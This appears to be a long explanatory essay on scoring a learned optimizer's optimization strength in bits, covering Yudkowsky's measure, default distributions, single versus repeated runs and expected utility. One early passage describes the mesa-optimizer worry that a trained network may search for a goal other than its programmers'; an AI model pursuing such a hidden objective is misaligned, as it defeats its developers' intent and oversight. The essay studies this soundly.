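# Measuring how strongly a learned optimizer steers outcomes from single and repeated runs

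## What is measured, and what counts as a run

A learned optimizer is a trained system that steers outcomes toward some goal. Examples include a chess program that learned by playing against itself and a language model agent that works through a list of software bugs. A learned optimizer's optimization strength is how far it moves outcomes toward the goal, compared with what would have happened without it. Researchers can estimate that strength from a single result or from the average of many, and the two estimates often differ.

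Suppose two coding agents each attempt the same hard bug once, and both deliver a flawless fix. The first agent would succeed in ninety-nine attempts out of a hundred, while the second would succeed in only one and happened to do so this time. Any score based only on the fix would be the same for both. A second attempt would probably reveal the difference, since the weaker agent would succeed twice in a row in only one of ten thousand pairs of attempts. Skill is the part of a result that would recur, on average, if the agent tried again, and luck is the rest.

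### Two meanings of "learned optimizer"

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what happens if training a neural network produces a network that is itself an optimizer. Training is an optimization process that searches for network weights that do well on an objective the programmers chose. The resulting network may only follow fixed habits, or it may also run its own search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the plan with the best predicted result. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek "mesa", meaning "below", in contrast to "meta", meaning "above"). Their main worry was that it might search for something other than what the programmers wanted.

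Part of their case for expecting such systems is a small model. Training can supply a fixed amount of optimization, P, and the system will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Any tuning that training does has to cover all N, so each situation gets only a share of it. A system that can do an amount x of optimizing on the spot brings the whole of x to whatever situation it is in, at a one-time training cost of f(x). Each situation then receives

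(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and training a system to have x = 10 uses 400 of it. Over ten situations, a system that relies only on habit gets 100 units per situation, while the searching system gets 60 + 10 = 70. Over a hundred situations, the habit system gets 10 and the searching system gets 6 + 10 = 16, so search does better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, which seems right. But it does show that a score based on results measures the whole sum, and cannot separate what training contributed from what the system's own search added.

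In another branch of machine learning, "learned optimizer" means a trained update rule. An update rule is a formula that turns a neural network's errors into small changes to its weights during training. Engineers usually write it by hand; Adam is the classic example. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, trained a network to compute the changes instead, and it outperformed generic hand-written rules on the kinds of task it had trained on. Training such a rule now takes far less compute. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, spent 4.5 GPU-hours training a rule on tiny image-classification tasks, then used it to train a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, a task a million times larger, where it outperformed a well-tuned variant of Adam. "Learned update rule" is a clearer name for these. Hubinger and colleagues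 mention them only to set them aside, but anyone who compares two such rules also has to ask how many runs are enough.

### Measuring behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues judge whether something is an optimizer by its internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching, not the cap. By that standard, one would have to find search inside a network before calling it an optimizer. They conceded that this would be hard, because neural networks are difficult to interpret and the field had no general, precise definition of "optimizer". There is still no definition that everyone accepts, according to *Optimization*, a reference page from Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematical theory of agents. Terms for the quantity also vary. Many writers use "optimization power" for what "strength" means above, while Dovetail uses "power" for optimization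 per unit of time, as in physics.

Behavioural measures of strength estimate how likely the observed outcome would have been without the system. They don't require proof that the system searches internally, so a network that wins every game through trained habits scores as high as one that does so by planning.

The drawback of this is that the bottle cap now gets a score too. Worse, anything looks like a strong optimizer if the goal is chosen to fit its behavior. A bottle cap scores perfectly if the goal is to behave like a bottle cap. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, discussed the same difficulty with a coin that always lands heads. Saying that the coin wants heads adds nothing to saying that it lands heads. Under Yudkowsky's compression test, attributing a goal and a strength to a system is useful if doing so shortens the total description of what happens. In practice,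 an evaluator can use a simpler safeguard and fix the goal before the run starts.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that compares several formulas for strength, raised a different objection. Suppose one button brings about the best possible world by the agent's standards and another delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores differ enormously. I think we should accept this difference.

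The score measures what a system brought about in its setting, not how hard the system worked or how clever it was.

Work on goal-directedness measures something related to steering strength. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) rates a model by how fully it uses the abilities it has, with 0 for random performance and 1 for full use. A model that is poor at measuring blocks but uses its abilities fully when stacking them can score near 1 and still build a bad tower, so its steering strength would be low. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from a utility function and measures how well a system's choices can be predicted by assuming that the system pursues it.

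Some researchers doubt that behaviour is enough to assess goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in a grid world and probed its internal activity, which held a coarse map of the grid. It concludes that characterising how agents represent and pursue goals requires looking inside them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that any numerical measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. The same doubt applies to strength scores, because they depend on the goal and baseline that the evaluator specified.

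### An eight-state puzzle

For example, a small puzzle might end in any of eight positions, numbered from 1 (most scrambled) to 8 (solved). In this puzzle, an outcome is one of these end positions, and a run is one complete attempt, from the scrambled start to an end position.

A preference ordering ranks the outcomes, with 8 above 7 and 7 above 6, but doesn't show how much better one is than another. A utility function does, by assigning a number to each outcome. If position 8 is worth 100, position 7 is worth 99, and the rest are worth less than 10, then finishing at 7 is almost as good as finishing at 8. If position 7 is worth only 10, finishing there is nearly a failure, although the ordering is the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that a good measure should reflect this difference, but the formulas it tries have problems, partly because utilities have no natural zero or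 unit. Yudkowsky's measure needs only the ordering, though he added that someone with a utility function who measured the consequences repeatedly might be able to rate an action or a plan as well as a final outcome.

The default distribution gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimizer were absent or acted at random. In the puzzle, each position has a probability of one in eight. In real settings, the default is less clear. For a coding agent, it might be an untouched program or a program with random edits, and those lead to different baselines. The commenter with the two buttons argued that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem, because a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a measure of strength has to account for that difference.

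The realised score is the strength score for the outcome of a single run. In bits, it is the base-2 logarithm of one over the default chance of doing at least as well, which gives 3 for position 8, 2 for position 7 and 1 for position 5. The expected score is the average realised score over all the runs the system might have had, weighted by their probabilities.

A steady solver always finishes at position 7 and scores 2 bits. An erratic solver finishes at position 8 half the time, scoring 3 bits, and at position 5 the other half, scoring 1 bit. Both have an expected score of 2 bits, but a comparison based on one run of each will always show one solver ahead.

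Evaluators also have to decide where a run begins and ends. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers optimized once, when they built it, while the machine has to optimize each game separately. A run might be a move, a game or a tournament, and the choice changes the score. If a solver completes two puzzles, the evaluator can count two runs of 3 bits each, or one long run of 6 bits with 64 possible joint results, even though the solver is equally strong in both cases. The measurement also depends on what the evaluator resets between runs. An easy shuffle counts as luck if the evaluator reshuffles the puzzle each time, but if every run starts from that same shuffle, its effect recurs and is counted as skill.

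### Means, noise and likelihood

The mean of a set of scores is their average. The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance. The erratic solver's scores of 3 and 1 both lie 1 bit from their mean of 2, so their standard deviation is 1 bit. The steady solver's standard deviation is 0.

Evaluators can't observe every run a system might have had, so they estimate the mean from the runs they have. The method they use, called an estimator, can go wrong through bias or noise. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average result and the true value, and noise is how much its results vary from one use to the next. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, illustrates the difference with thermometers. Taking more readings helps if a thermometer fluctuates at random, which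 is noise, but not if it always reads two degrees too high, which is bias with no noise.

Attempts to remove noise can introduce bias. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warned against lowering a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, just to get steadier scores. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly across the questions from one third to one, with a mean of two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it correctly answers every question on which its chance was above one half, which is three quarters of them. This removes the run-to-run noise, but the expected score rises from two thirds to three quarters because the model now behaves differently.

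Averaging independent runs reduces the noise without this side effect. The average of two runs of the erratic solver is 3 bits a quarter of the time, 1 bit a quarter of the time, and 2 bits the remaining half, when one run is good and the other is bad. In general, variances add across independent runs, so the sum of n runs has n times the variance of one run. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n squared, which leaves one nth of the variance of a single run. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the standard deviation of the average, called the standard error, is that of a single run divided by the square root of n. For the erratic solver it is 1 bit after one run, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

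The rule fails when runs are not independent. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but accounting for the grouping of questions by passage raised it to 1.34. Ten runs that share one lucky start are not independent either, and may provide little more information than one.

A report of an average should also state what the average is meant to estimate. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same answers can be used to estimate both, but the estimate for the wider population is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population.

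Classical test theory, the statistics of exams and psychological tests, separates skill from luck by writing an observed score as X = T + E, a true score plus an error. Brennan (2021) explains that most treatments define the true score as the expected value of the observed score over replications of the measurement. The error therefore averages zero by definition. For the erratic solver, T is 2 bits and E is either +1 or −1. These errors cancel over all the runs the solver might have had, but may not cancel over the three or four that somebody recorded.

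Likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a hypothesis is true. For the two coding agents, a single flawless fix has likelihood 0.99 if the agent is reliable and 0.01 if it is not, so one success favours reliability by 99 to 1. But this evidence is equally strong for both agents, and for one of them it is misleading. The pool of candidates also matters. If an evaluator tries a thousand unreliable agents and one reliable agent, about ten of the unreliable ones will succeed, so most of the flawless fixes will be due to luck.

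## Scoring a single outcome in bits

One flawless fix cannot show whether an agent is skilled or lucky, but an evaluator can still ask how often a result that good would turn up without the agent. The realised score, which follows Yudkowsky's 2008 measure, turns the answer into a number. The evaluator ranks the outcomes, adds up the default probabilities of all those at least as good as the one that occurred, counting that one too, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the total:

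score(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here x is the outcome and P is the probability under the default distribution. *Measuring Optimization Power* compares the total to a target and gives a higher score when the system hits a smaller target.

On the eight-state puzzle, the scores run from 0 to 3 bits:

| End position | Default chance of doing at least as well | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
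| 8 (solved) | 1/8 | 3 |
| 7 | 2/8 | 2 |
| 6 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 4 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 1 (most scrambled) | 8/8 | 0 |

Each extra bit halves the default chance of doing at least as well. Steps near the top of the ranking therefore add more bits than steps near the bottom. Moving from position 7 to 8 adds one bit, while moving from 1 to 2 adds about a fifth of a bit.

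The outcomes need not be equally likely. In MacDermott's 2023 example, a robot is in a messy room that can end up tidy or untidy. The owner puts the chance that the room would end up tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2 to the eleventh power. A robot that failed would score 0, because both outcomes are at least as good as an untidy room and their probabilities add up to 1.

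### What a bit means

Eleven bits is as surprising as eleven heads in a row from a fair coin. Statisticians use the same calculation and the same picture. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, start from a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some hypothesis is true, and take minus its base-2 logarithm. The usual threshold for statistical significance, a p-value of 0.05, comes to 4.3 bits, or barely more than four heads in a row. Particle physicists ask for nearly 22 bits before they announce a discovery. (The resemblance has also drawn the complaint that Yudkowsky's measure repeats the error of p-values, which matters once somebody uses a score to infer how strong a system is.)

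Yudkowsky took the logarithm because the raw probabilities are so small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. On the log scale, a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits and a one-in-a-trillion result scores 39.9.

The log scale also shows progress that is hard to see in a success rate. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), which measures the value of AI agents' components in bits, gives the example of a component that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰. The component looks useless on a chart of success rates because the agent still fails more than 99.9% of the time, but it provides 90 of the 100 bits the agent needed to reach certain success.

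Bits do not measure the value of an outcome, however. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world survives and is equally likely to be in either position. Forcing it into the position that saves the world scores one bit, the same as calling a coin toss correctly.

*How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 online discussion whose participants included Stuart Armstrong and Tim Tyler, considers the opposite case. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to hit than the best human one but only slightly better, and nobody would need to fear that AI. One reply attributed this to the problem, which leaves little room for improvement. Suppose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. The first bit of optimization then secures at least 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add no more than 0.01.

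### Adding scores across problems

Scores on unrelated problems add, because the probabilities of independent events multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Suppose a system reaches the best quarter of the outcomes on one problem, which scores 2 bits, and the best eighth on another, unrelated problem, which scores 3 bits. The default chance of doing at least as well on both is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which scores 5 bits.

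Bits from separate outcomes add up only if the outcomes would have occurred independently. Suppose the robot tidies two rooms, each of which had a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without it. If those chances were independent, the robot scores 22 bits. But if only a cleaner who always does both rooms could have tidied them, the default chance of two tidy rooms is still 1 in 2,048, and the robot scores 11 bits.

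The sum also depends on how the evaluator ranks the joint results. Suppose a solver finishes two eight-state puzzles, both at position 7, and scores 2 bits on each. Four of the 64 possible pairs of positions are at least as good on both puzzles, so the joint score is 4 bits, the sum of the separate scores. But an evaluator who ranks pairs by their total would also count a 6 and an 8, in either order, as equally good. Six pairs then qualify, and the joint score falls to 3.4 bits. The separate scores add up exactly only if a better result on one puzzle can't make up for a worse result on the other.

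### What a system with no skill scores

A system that picks an end position at random will sometimes solve the puzzle and score 3 bits. Scores can't fall below 0, so its unlucky runs don't offset its lucky ones. Its average score is the mean of the table's last column, about 1.09 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.95.

A system that behaves like the default scores higher on average when outcomes vary continuously, as times and distances do, than when they are discrete. Let p be the default chance of doing at least as well as the outcome that occurred. In the continuous case, the system lands in the top 10% of default outcomes 10% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score exceeds s bits exactly when p is less than 2⁻ˢ, which happens with probability 2⁻ˢ. Half of these runs therefore score more than 1 bit,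 one in eight more than 3, and one in 1,024 more than 10.

This pattern is an exponential distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Greenland and Rafi (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, give the same mean for their version of the score when the tested hypothesis is true.

Discrete outcomes lower a random system's average score because each outcome is counted among those at least as good as itself. On the puzzle, for example, a random system scores more than 1.5 bits only at positions 7 and 8, which it reaches a quarter of the time. On a continuous scale, it would score more than 1.5 bits 35% of the time. The average is lower when there are fewer outcomes and they are less evenly distributed. A fair coin toss averages half a bit. MacDermott's room, left alone, scores 11 bits once in 2,048 times and otherwise 0, for an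 average of 0.005 bits.

Whether an average of 1 bit is a good score therefore depends on the task. On a task with continuous outcomes, it is worse than the average expected by chance. In the messy room, it is nearly 200 times the chance average, and the robot must be succeeding about one time in eleven.

The surplus grows when evaluators add scores. Over ten independent tasks with continuous outcomes, a system with no skill scores a total of 14.4 bits on average. A random system reaches that total 46% of the time, so the total provides only 1.1 bits of evidence against chance, whereas a single score of 14.4 bits would correspond to a one-in-22,000 outcome. Greenland and Rafi called such scores additive in early drafts but then corrected themselves. They recommend comparing the sum with its distribution under chance and converting the resulting probability back into bits.

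An evaluator could also subtract the chance average from every score. According to Greenland and Rafi, the statistician I. J. Good did this in the 1950s. They chose not to, because results below the average become negative, and negative evidence against a hypothesis is hard to interpret. For optimization strength, negative values seem useful. A system that always leaves the puzzle at position 1 has a raw score of 0, which suggests it has no effect. Subtracting the chance average of 1.09 makes the score negative, which is appropriate because a random system would finish higher.

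Some later measures have the zero built in. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* subtracts the predictive accuracy of a uniform distribution, so that its values are relative to chance. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, fixes in advance a set of outcomes that are valid but rare under passive conditions, and calculates how much more likely the system makes them:

lift = (P(set with the system) − P(set without it)) / P(set without it)

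If the set contains only the solved position, a solver that always succeeds has a lift of (1 − 1/8)/(1/8) = 7, and a random one has a lift of 0. But calculating lift requires the system's probability of reaching the set, which we can't determine from a single run.

### Whose default distribution?

Some critics object that the default distribution exists only in an observer's mind. A tidy room would not surprise an observer who understood the robot completely. If the score measures surprise, the robot seems to stop being an optimizer as soon as somebody understands it.

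The score depends on the chance that the room would have become tidy without the robot, so learning how the robot works doesn't change it. Learning about the room can raise or lower it. If the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed messy, and lowers that chance to 1 in 4,096, the robot's score should rise to 12 bits. If the owner finds out that a flatmate would have cleaned up with a probability of one half, the score falls to 1 bit.

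This resolves the paradox, but the score still depends on somebody's beliefs. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) makes the same point about surprise scores in statistics, which indicate something only under the assumptions the analyst has specified. MacDermott's solution was a controlled experiment with two runs. In the first, the robot is put in the messy room and the outcome is recorded. In the second, the room is set up the same way and the outcome is recorded without the robot, so nobody has to imagine what would happen in its absence.

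The experiment needs many trials when the default chance is small. Suppose an evaluator leaves a hundred rooms alone and none becomes tidy. Estimating the chance as zero would give the robot an infinite score. A standard rule of thumb is that if something never happens in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A hundred rooms that all stay untidy therefore support a score of at least 5 bits. Supporting the full 11 bits would take about 6,000 such rooms, even though the robot ran only once.

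When the default is a computer model that assigns probabilities to its own outputs, the evaluator can sometimes avoid sampling. *Agentic System as Compressor* describes a task in which a model fills in hidden parts of protein sequences. Estimating its success rate by trial would take an enormous number of samples, but a single pass through the model was enough to show that supplying a related protein as a template was worth 84 bits per sequence. The probability of one particular sequence would not be enough to compute Yudkowsky's score, which also includes the probabilities of all other sequences that are at least as good.

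Using a control also requires deciding what counts as the same outcome. A tidy room with a robot in it is strictly a different state of the world from a tidy room without one, a difficulty that Armstrong raised in 2012. The practical solution is to describe outcomes coarsely, recording only the features that the preference ordering depends on, such as whether the floor is clear.

People often use a default without noticing it. Yudkowsky suggests that people judge a solution against what they could do without effort, so anything obvious to them scores almost nothing. That would explain why people can watch machines improve and still say there has been no progress in AI. If the default in the puzzle is a competent amateur who is equally likely to finish at position 7 or 8, solving the puzzle scores 1 bit instead of 3, and finishing at position 7 scores 0.

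Both figures are correct for their own baselines, so a score without a stated baseline means very little. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems, and offered the measure as a standard for rougher methods to approximate.

### Large outcome spaces and easy tasks

Tyler complained that the score mostly reflects the size of the outcome space. Armstrong illustrated this with an agent that has to print a whole number and prefers small ones. It prints 0, the obvious choice. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are ten billion possible outputs and the agent scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66 bits for the same decision.

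The score doubles because the calculation treats all outputs as equally likely. Extra digits affect the score only if the printer would use them without the agent. If either printer would print 0 half the time on its own, the agent scores 1 bit on both. If the printers produce random digits by default, a 0 from the printer with more digits is ten billion times rarer, and I see no reason to reject the higher score.

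Counting outcomes fails when there are infinitely many. Suppose an agent can name any whole number and prefers large ones. Whatever number it names, only finitely many are worse and infinitely many are at least as good, so every answer scores 0. Giving the outcomes default probabilities that add up to 1 solves the problem. If a default program names 1 half of the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time and so on, an agent that names 11 scores 10 bits.

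A more stubborn problem is that the score ignores how difficult a task is. A commenter in *How to measure optimisation power* compares finding the number that brings another number up to a given total, which takes a single subtraction, with finding the true-or-false values that make a complicated logical formula true, for which nobody has a fast general method. We can easily choose versions of the two tasks in which a random guess has the same chance of success. A pocket calculator that does the first would then get the same score as a machine that could solve any such formula.

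Yudkowsky faced a similar question about whether finding the top of a single hill should count for less than finding the highest of many peaks. He answered that difficulty depends on who is searching, since a problem that stops one kind of search may be trivial for another, and that the measure is only about how rare the result is. This defence seems fair, but it means the scores can only rank systems on the same task with the same default distribution. A system with 30 bits on one task isn't necessarily more capable than a system with 20 bits on another.

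### Favourable circumstances

Armstrong pointed out that, by this measure, an idiot king is a stronger optimizer than a brilliant peasant, because the king gets more of what he wants. Similarly, a naive search program running on the whole internet can outscore a much better program running on Colossus, a codebreaking computer from the 1940s. Armstrong did not see this as a defect, because the aim was to measure how powerful a system is in its actual position.

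An evaluator can separate a king's contribution from that of his throne by changing the default distribution. Suppose the king wants a new bridge and gets it. If the default is a randomly chosen subject with the same wish, who would get the bridge one time in 1,024, the king scores 10 bits. If the default is a randomly chosen person on the same throne, who would get it half the time, he scores 1 bit, and the throne accounts for the other 9.

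The score also depends on computing resources. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Tyler argued that the measure gives the highest score to exhaustive search, an unintelligent algorithm that always finds the best option because it tries every possibility. Armstrong replied that the score depends on the outcome the system achieves. If somebody is going to smash the machine in a year and exhaustive search would take longer than that, it achieves nothing. Tyler objected that the same algorithm would then get one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. Armstrong agreed, and concluded that a score belongs to a whole system, including its code, its hardware and the power available to it, rather than to an algorithm alone.

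An AI agent's score should be reported with the time limit, computing budget and tools that produced it. Yudkowsky separately proposed measuring intelligence by dividing the bits by the resources used, which would give exhaustive search a very low score.

Unfavourable circumstances can also hide a system's strength. In Armstrong's example, a system wants to compose a brilliant sonnet while in the Andromeda galaxy. It will almost certainly fail and get a low score, though it may well be more dangerous than a system content to write its sonnet on Earth.

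### The lottery winner

Suppose a million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with a single prize. The winner's outcome had a default chance of one in a million, so the winner scores 19.9 bits and everybody else scores 0. Someone who won by rigging the draw would also score 19.9 bits.

Changing the baseline does not help here as it did with the king. The default already describes a person with a ticket in the same draw, and the winner did nothing that the other players did not do. A reader of Armstrong's made the objection in terms of money: buying a ticket loses money on average, and it was still a bad decision for the person who won. Armstrong answered that anyone who could simply choose between winning and not winning would be right to choose winning. Players can't choose that. They choose a ticket, which is a gamble over outcomes, and a score for the gamble has to take in the draws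 that the player would have lost. (Armstrong also argued that mixtures of outcomes are awkward to score in bits.)

How well a high score indicates skill depends on the domain. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* ranked games by how much intelligence can influence the outcome, from fair roulette (not at all) through blackjack (a little) to chess and Go. A high score in roulette is always luck, so an evaluator can ignore it, while a high score in chess is good evidence of skill. Most tasks people give AI agents lie somewhere in between, and a single score doesn't show how much of it would recur.

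Averaging over runs distinguishes the ticket holder who rigs the lottery from the one who plays honestly. The rigger averages 19.9 bits however many draws there are. An honest player's expected score is 19.9 divided by a million, or 0.00002 bits, the same as under the default distribution. But an honest player who wins once and then loses the next nine draws still averages 2 bits over the ten, a hundred thousand times the expected score.

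## Averaging over repeated runs

Averaging over many draws separates an honest lottery player from one who rigs the lottery. To measure a system's strength this way, an evaluator can score each run in bits and average the bits, or average the value of the outcomes and then calculate how rare such a good average is. The two methods can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

### Pressure and power

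A commenter on Yudkowsky's measure proposed separate names for what a system did and what it tends to do. Optimization pressure is the number of bits it actually produced, on one occasion or several. Optimization power is its expected score:

power = Σ Q(x) · score(x)

Q(x) is the probability that a run of the system ends at outcome x, and Σ means summing over all outcomes. The default distribution determines each outcome's score, and the system's distribution Q determines how much weight that score gets.

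The commenter uses a variant of the eight-state puzzle in which positions 1 to 6 are equally bad, 7 is better and 8 is best. A solver always reaches 7 or 8, but nobody knows how often it reaches each. In three runs it finishes at 7, 7 and 8, scoring 2, 2 and 3 bits. The total pressure exerted is 7 bits, and the average is 7/3, or about 2.33 bits per run.

That average is one estimate of the solver's power. The commenter preferred to estimate the probabilities first, using Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. One success in three runs becomes two in five, so the estimated chance of position 8 is 2/5 and the chance of position 7 is 3/5. The expected score is then 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 3 = 2.4 bits. (The original comment attaches the 2/5 to the wrong position and leaves a minus sign out of its formula, but the idea survives both slips.)

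Either estimate can be far from the truth. The commenter worried that the solver might have been unlucky and might really reach position 8 in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, for a power of almost 3 bits. Such a solver would produce this record only about three times in a hundred million. More plausibly, the solver could reach position 8 in 80% of its runs, for a power of 2.8 bits. It would then get there exactly once in three runs about one time in ten.

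The commenter also applied the distinction to people. Someone's life might happen to move the world by a trillion bits, even though the average would be only a million if the universe were rerun from their birth with a few irrelevant details changed. Treating the trillion as that person's power would overstate it by a factor of a million. Nobody can rerun the universe, so any estimate of power for a system that runs only once depends entirely on a model of runs that never took place.

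The commenter was unsure whether power, like the original score, adds across unrelated problems. It does whenever the realised scores add, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A solver with a power of 2.4 bits on one puzzle and 1 bit on another has 3.4 bits on the pair. Running the solver a hundred times on the same puzzle multiplies the pressure by about a hundred but does not change its power per run.

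These names are not standard. Another commenter, on *Measuring Optimization Power*, used "pressure" to mean effort, which is roughly the number of search rounds a system performs times the resources each round uses. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, wanted "power" to mean bits per unit of time.

### What an average of bits rewards

On the original puzzle, the steady solver (always 7) and the erratic one (8 or 5, equally often) both average 2 bits. Armstrong used the same pair in 2012 to argue that bits should not be averaged at all. (He numbered the states from 0, so his gamble was half X7 and half X4, and his sure thing was X6.)

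He first asked whether the score behaves like entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, to which Yudkowsky had compared it. The entropy of a mixture of two separate states is the average of their entropies plus an amount for not knowing which state you have, which is 1 bit for an even split. If the score worked the same way, the erratic solver would get 2 + 1 = 3 bits, as much as a solver that finishes at 8 every time. That can't be right, since half of the erratic solver's runs end somewhere worse. The score should therefore leave out the extra bit, which reflects only uncertainty about the outcome.

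Armstrong objects that the remaining option, the plain average, ignores how much better one outcome is than another. If the utility of position 8 rises to ten trillion and nothing else changes, it still scores 3 bits because it is still the best of eight equally likely outcomes. The two solvers therefore still tie at 2 bits, though anyone with those utilities would much rather have the erratic one. If the utility of position 7 then rises to ten trillion minus one, the solvers still tie, but the steady one is now far more valuable.

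A tie is a mild failure. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who looked for a better formula in 2023, found a case with three outcomes where the average puts the worse system first. Each outcome has a default probability of one third:

| Outcome | Utility | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 4 | 1.58 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.58 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 |

One system always brings about the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3 and its expected score is 0.58 bits. Another brings about the best outcome half the time and the worst outcome the other half. Its expected utility is lower, at 2, but its expected score is higher, at half of 1.58, or 0.79 bits.

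The average prefers the gamble because it values the step from middle to best at one bit and the step from worst to middle at only 0.58, whereas the utilities put three quarters of the value in the lower step. Averaging bits therefore still uses a utility function, with values of 0, 0.58 and 1.58, which nobody chose to reflect what the outcomes are worth. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), an essay from the AI Safety Camp research programme, makes the general point that once the evaluator averages the bits, the best optimizer is the one that collects the most expected reward, with bits as the reward.

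Training a system to maximise its average bits would push it toward gambles. On the eight-state puzzle, a solver that always finishes at 7 averages 2 bits. A solver that reaches 8 two times in three and otherwise leaves the puzzle at position 1, the most scrambled state, also averages 2 bits.

The reward also depends on the baseline, even when preferences stay the same. The 2024 essay compares two agents. One reaches the best state half the time and the third-best the other half, while its rival reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best 1% of the time. The essay argues that a preference ordering alone cannot decide between them. On the eight-state puzzle, with equal default probabilities, the first agent averages 2.21 bits and its rival 1.99. If there are instead only four states, with default probabilities of 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4 from best to worst, the third-best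 state is easier to reach and scores only 0.42 bits. The first agent's average then falls to 1.71, while its rival's barely changes, at 1.98. The rival now scores higher, although both agents' behavior and the ranking of the states are the same as before.

An ordering alone can settle some comparisons. If one solver is at least as likely as another to reach position 8, at least as likely to reach 7 or better, and so on down the list, then its expected utility is at least as high under any utilities that respect the ordering, and so are its average bits. The ordering alone can't settle the comparison when each system is ahead at a different level, as these two agents are.

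### Six requirements and what they leave

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried to put utilities into the formula directly. One version measures utility from the worst outcome and asks what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the three-outcome case, the middle outcome then scores 0, because the worst outcome contributes nothing and all the expected utility comes from the middle outcome and the best one. The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Adding one with a utility of minus one million makes the differences between the others negligible, and the middle outcome's score returns to almost exactly Yudkowsky's 0.58.

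They also examined an idea from the researcher John Wentworth, which turns utilities into a probability distribution by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to its utility. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcomes in a code built for that distribution. The equivalence is exact, but one extra unit of utility always equals one extra bit, so the number of bits depends on the unit used. The sure middle outcome beats the gamble by 1 bit if the evaluator records utilities in dollars, and by 100 bits if the evaluator records the same utilities in cents.

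After these attempts they wrote down what a good measure should satisfy. It takes a default distribution P, a system's distribution Q and a utility function u, and returns a number:

1. Small changes in P, Q or u make only small changes in the number.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive factor changes nothing.
3. Adding the same constant to every utility changes nothing.
4. A system whose expected utility equals the default's scores zero.
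5. A system with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. A system that acts like A with probability λ, and otherwise like B, scores λ times A's score plus (1 − λ) times B's.

A seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird", was deliberately informal. An interesting measure would do for utility what Shannon's information did for probability, and lead to ideas that are hard to reach by thinking about utility alone.

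The sixth requirement, linearity, connects single runs to repeated ones. It holds exactly when the system's score is the average of the scores for individual outcomes. Average bits satisfy it, and they are also unaffected by rescaling or shifting the utilities. They violate the other three requirements. They violate the fifth in the three-outcome gamble, and the fourth because a system that does no better than the default still has a positive average. They also violate the requirement about small changes. As the worst outcome's utility rises from 0 toward 3, the middle outcome stays at 0.58 bits until the two tie, when it drops to 0 because every outcome is now at least as good.

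Can anything satisfy all six? Yes, but only expected utility in new units. The proof is short. By linearity, there is some number v(x) for each outcome, and a system's score is the average of v over its runs. By the fifth requirement, a gamble has a higher average v whenever it has a higher average u, so the two functions rank all gambles alike. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about choice under risk implies that two such functions can differ only in their unit and their zero point, so v = a·u + b for some positive a. The default must score zero, which fixes b. What remains is

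score = a · (expected utility with the system − expected utility without it).

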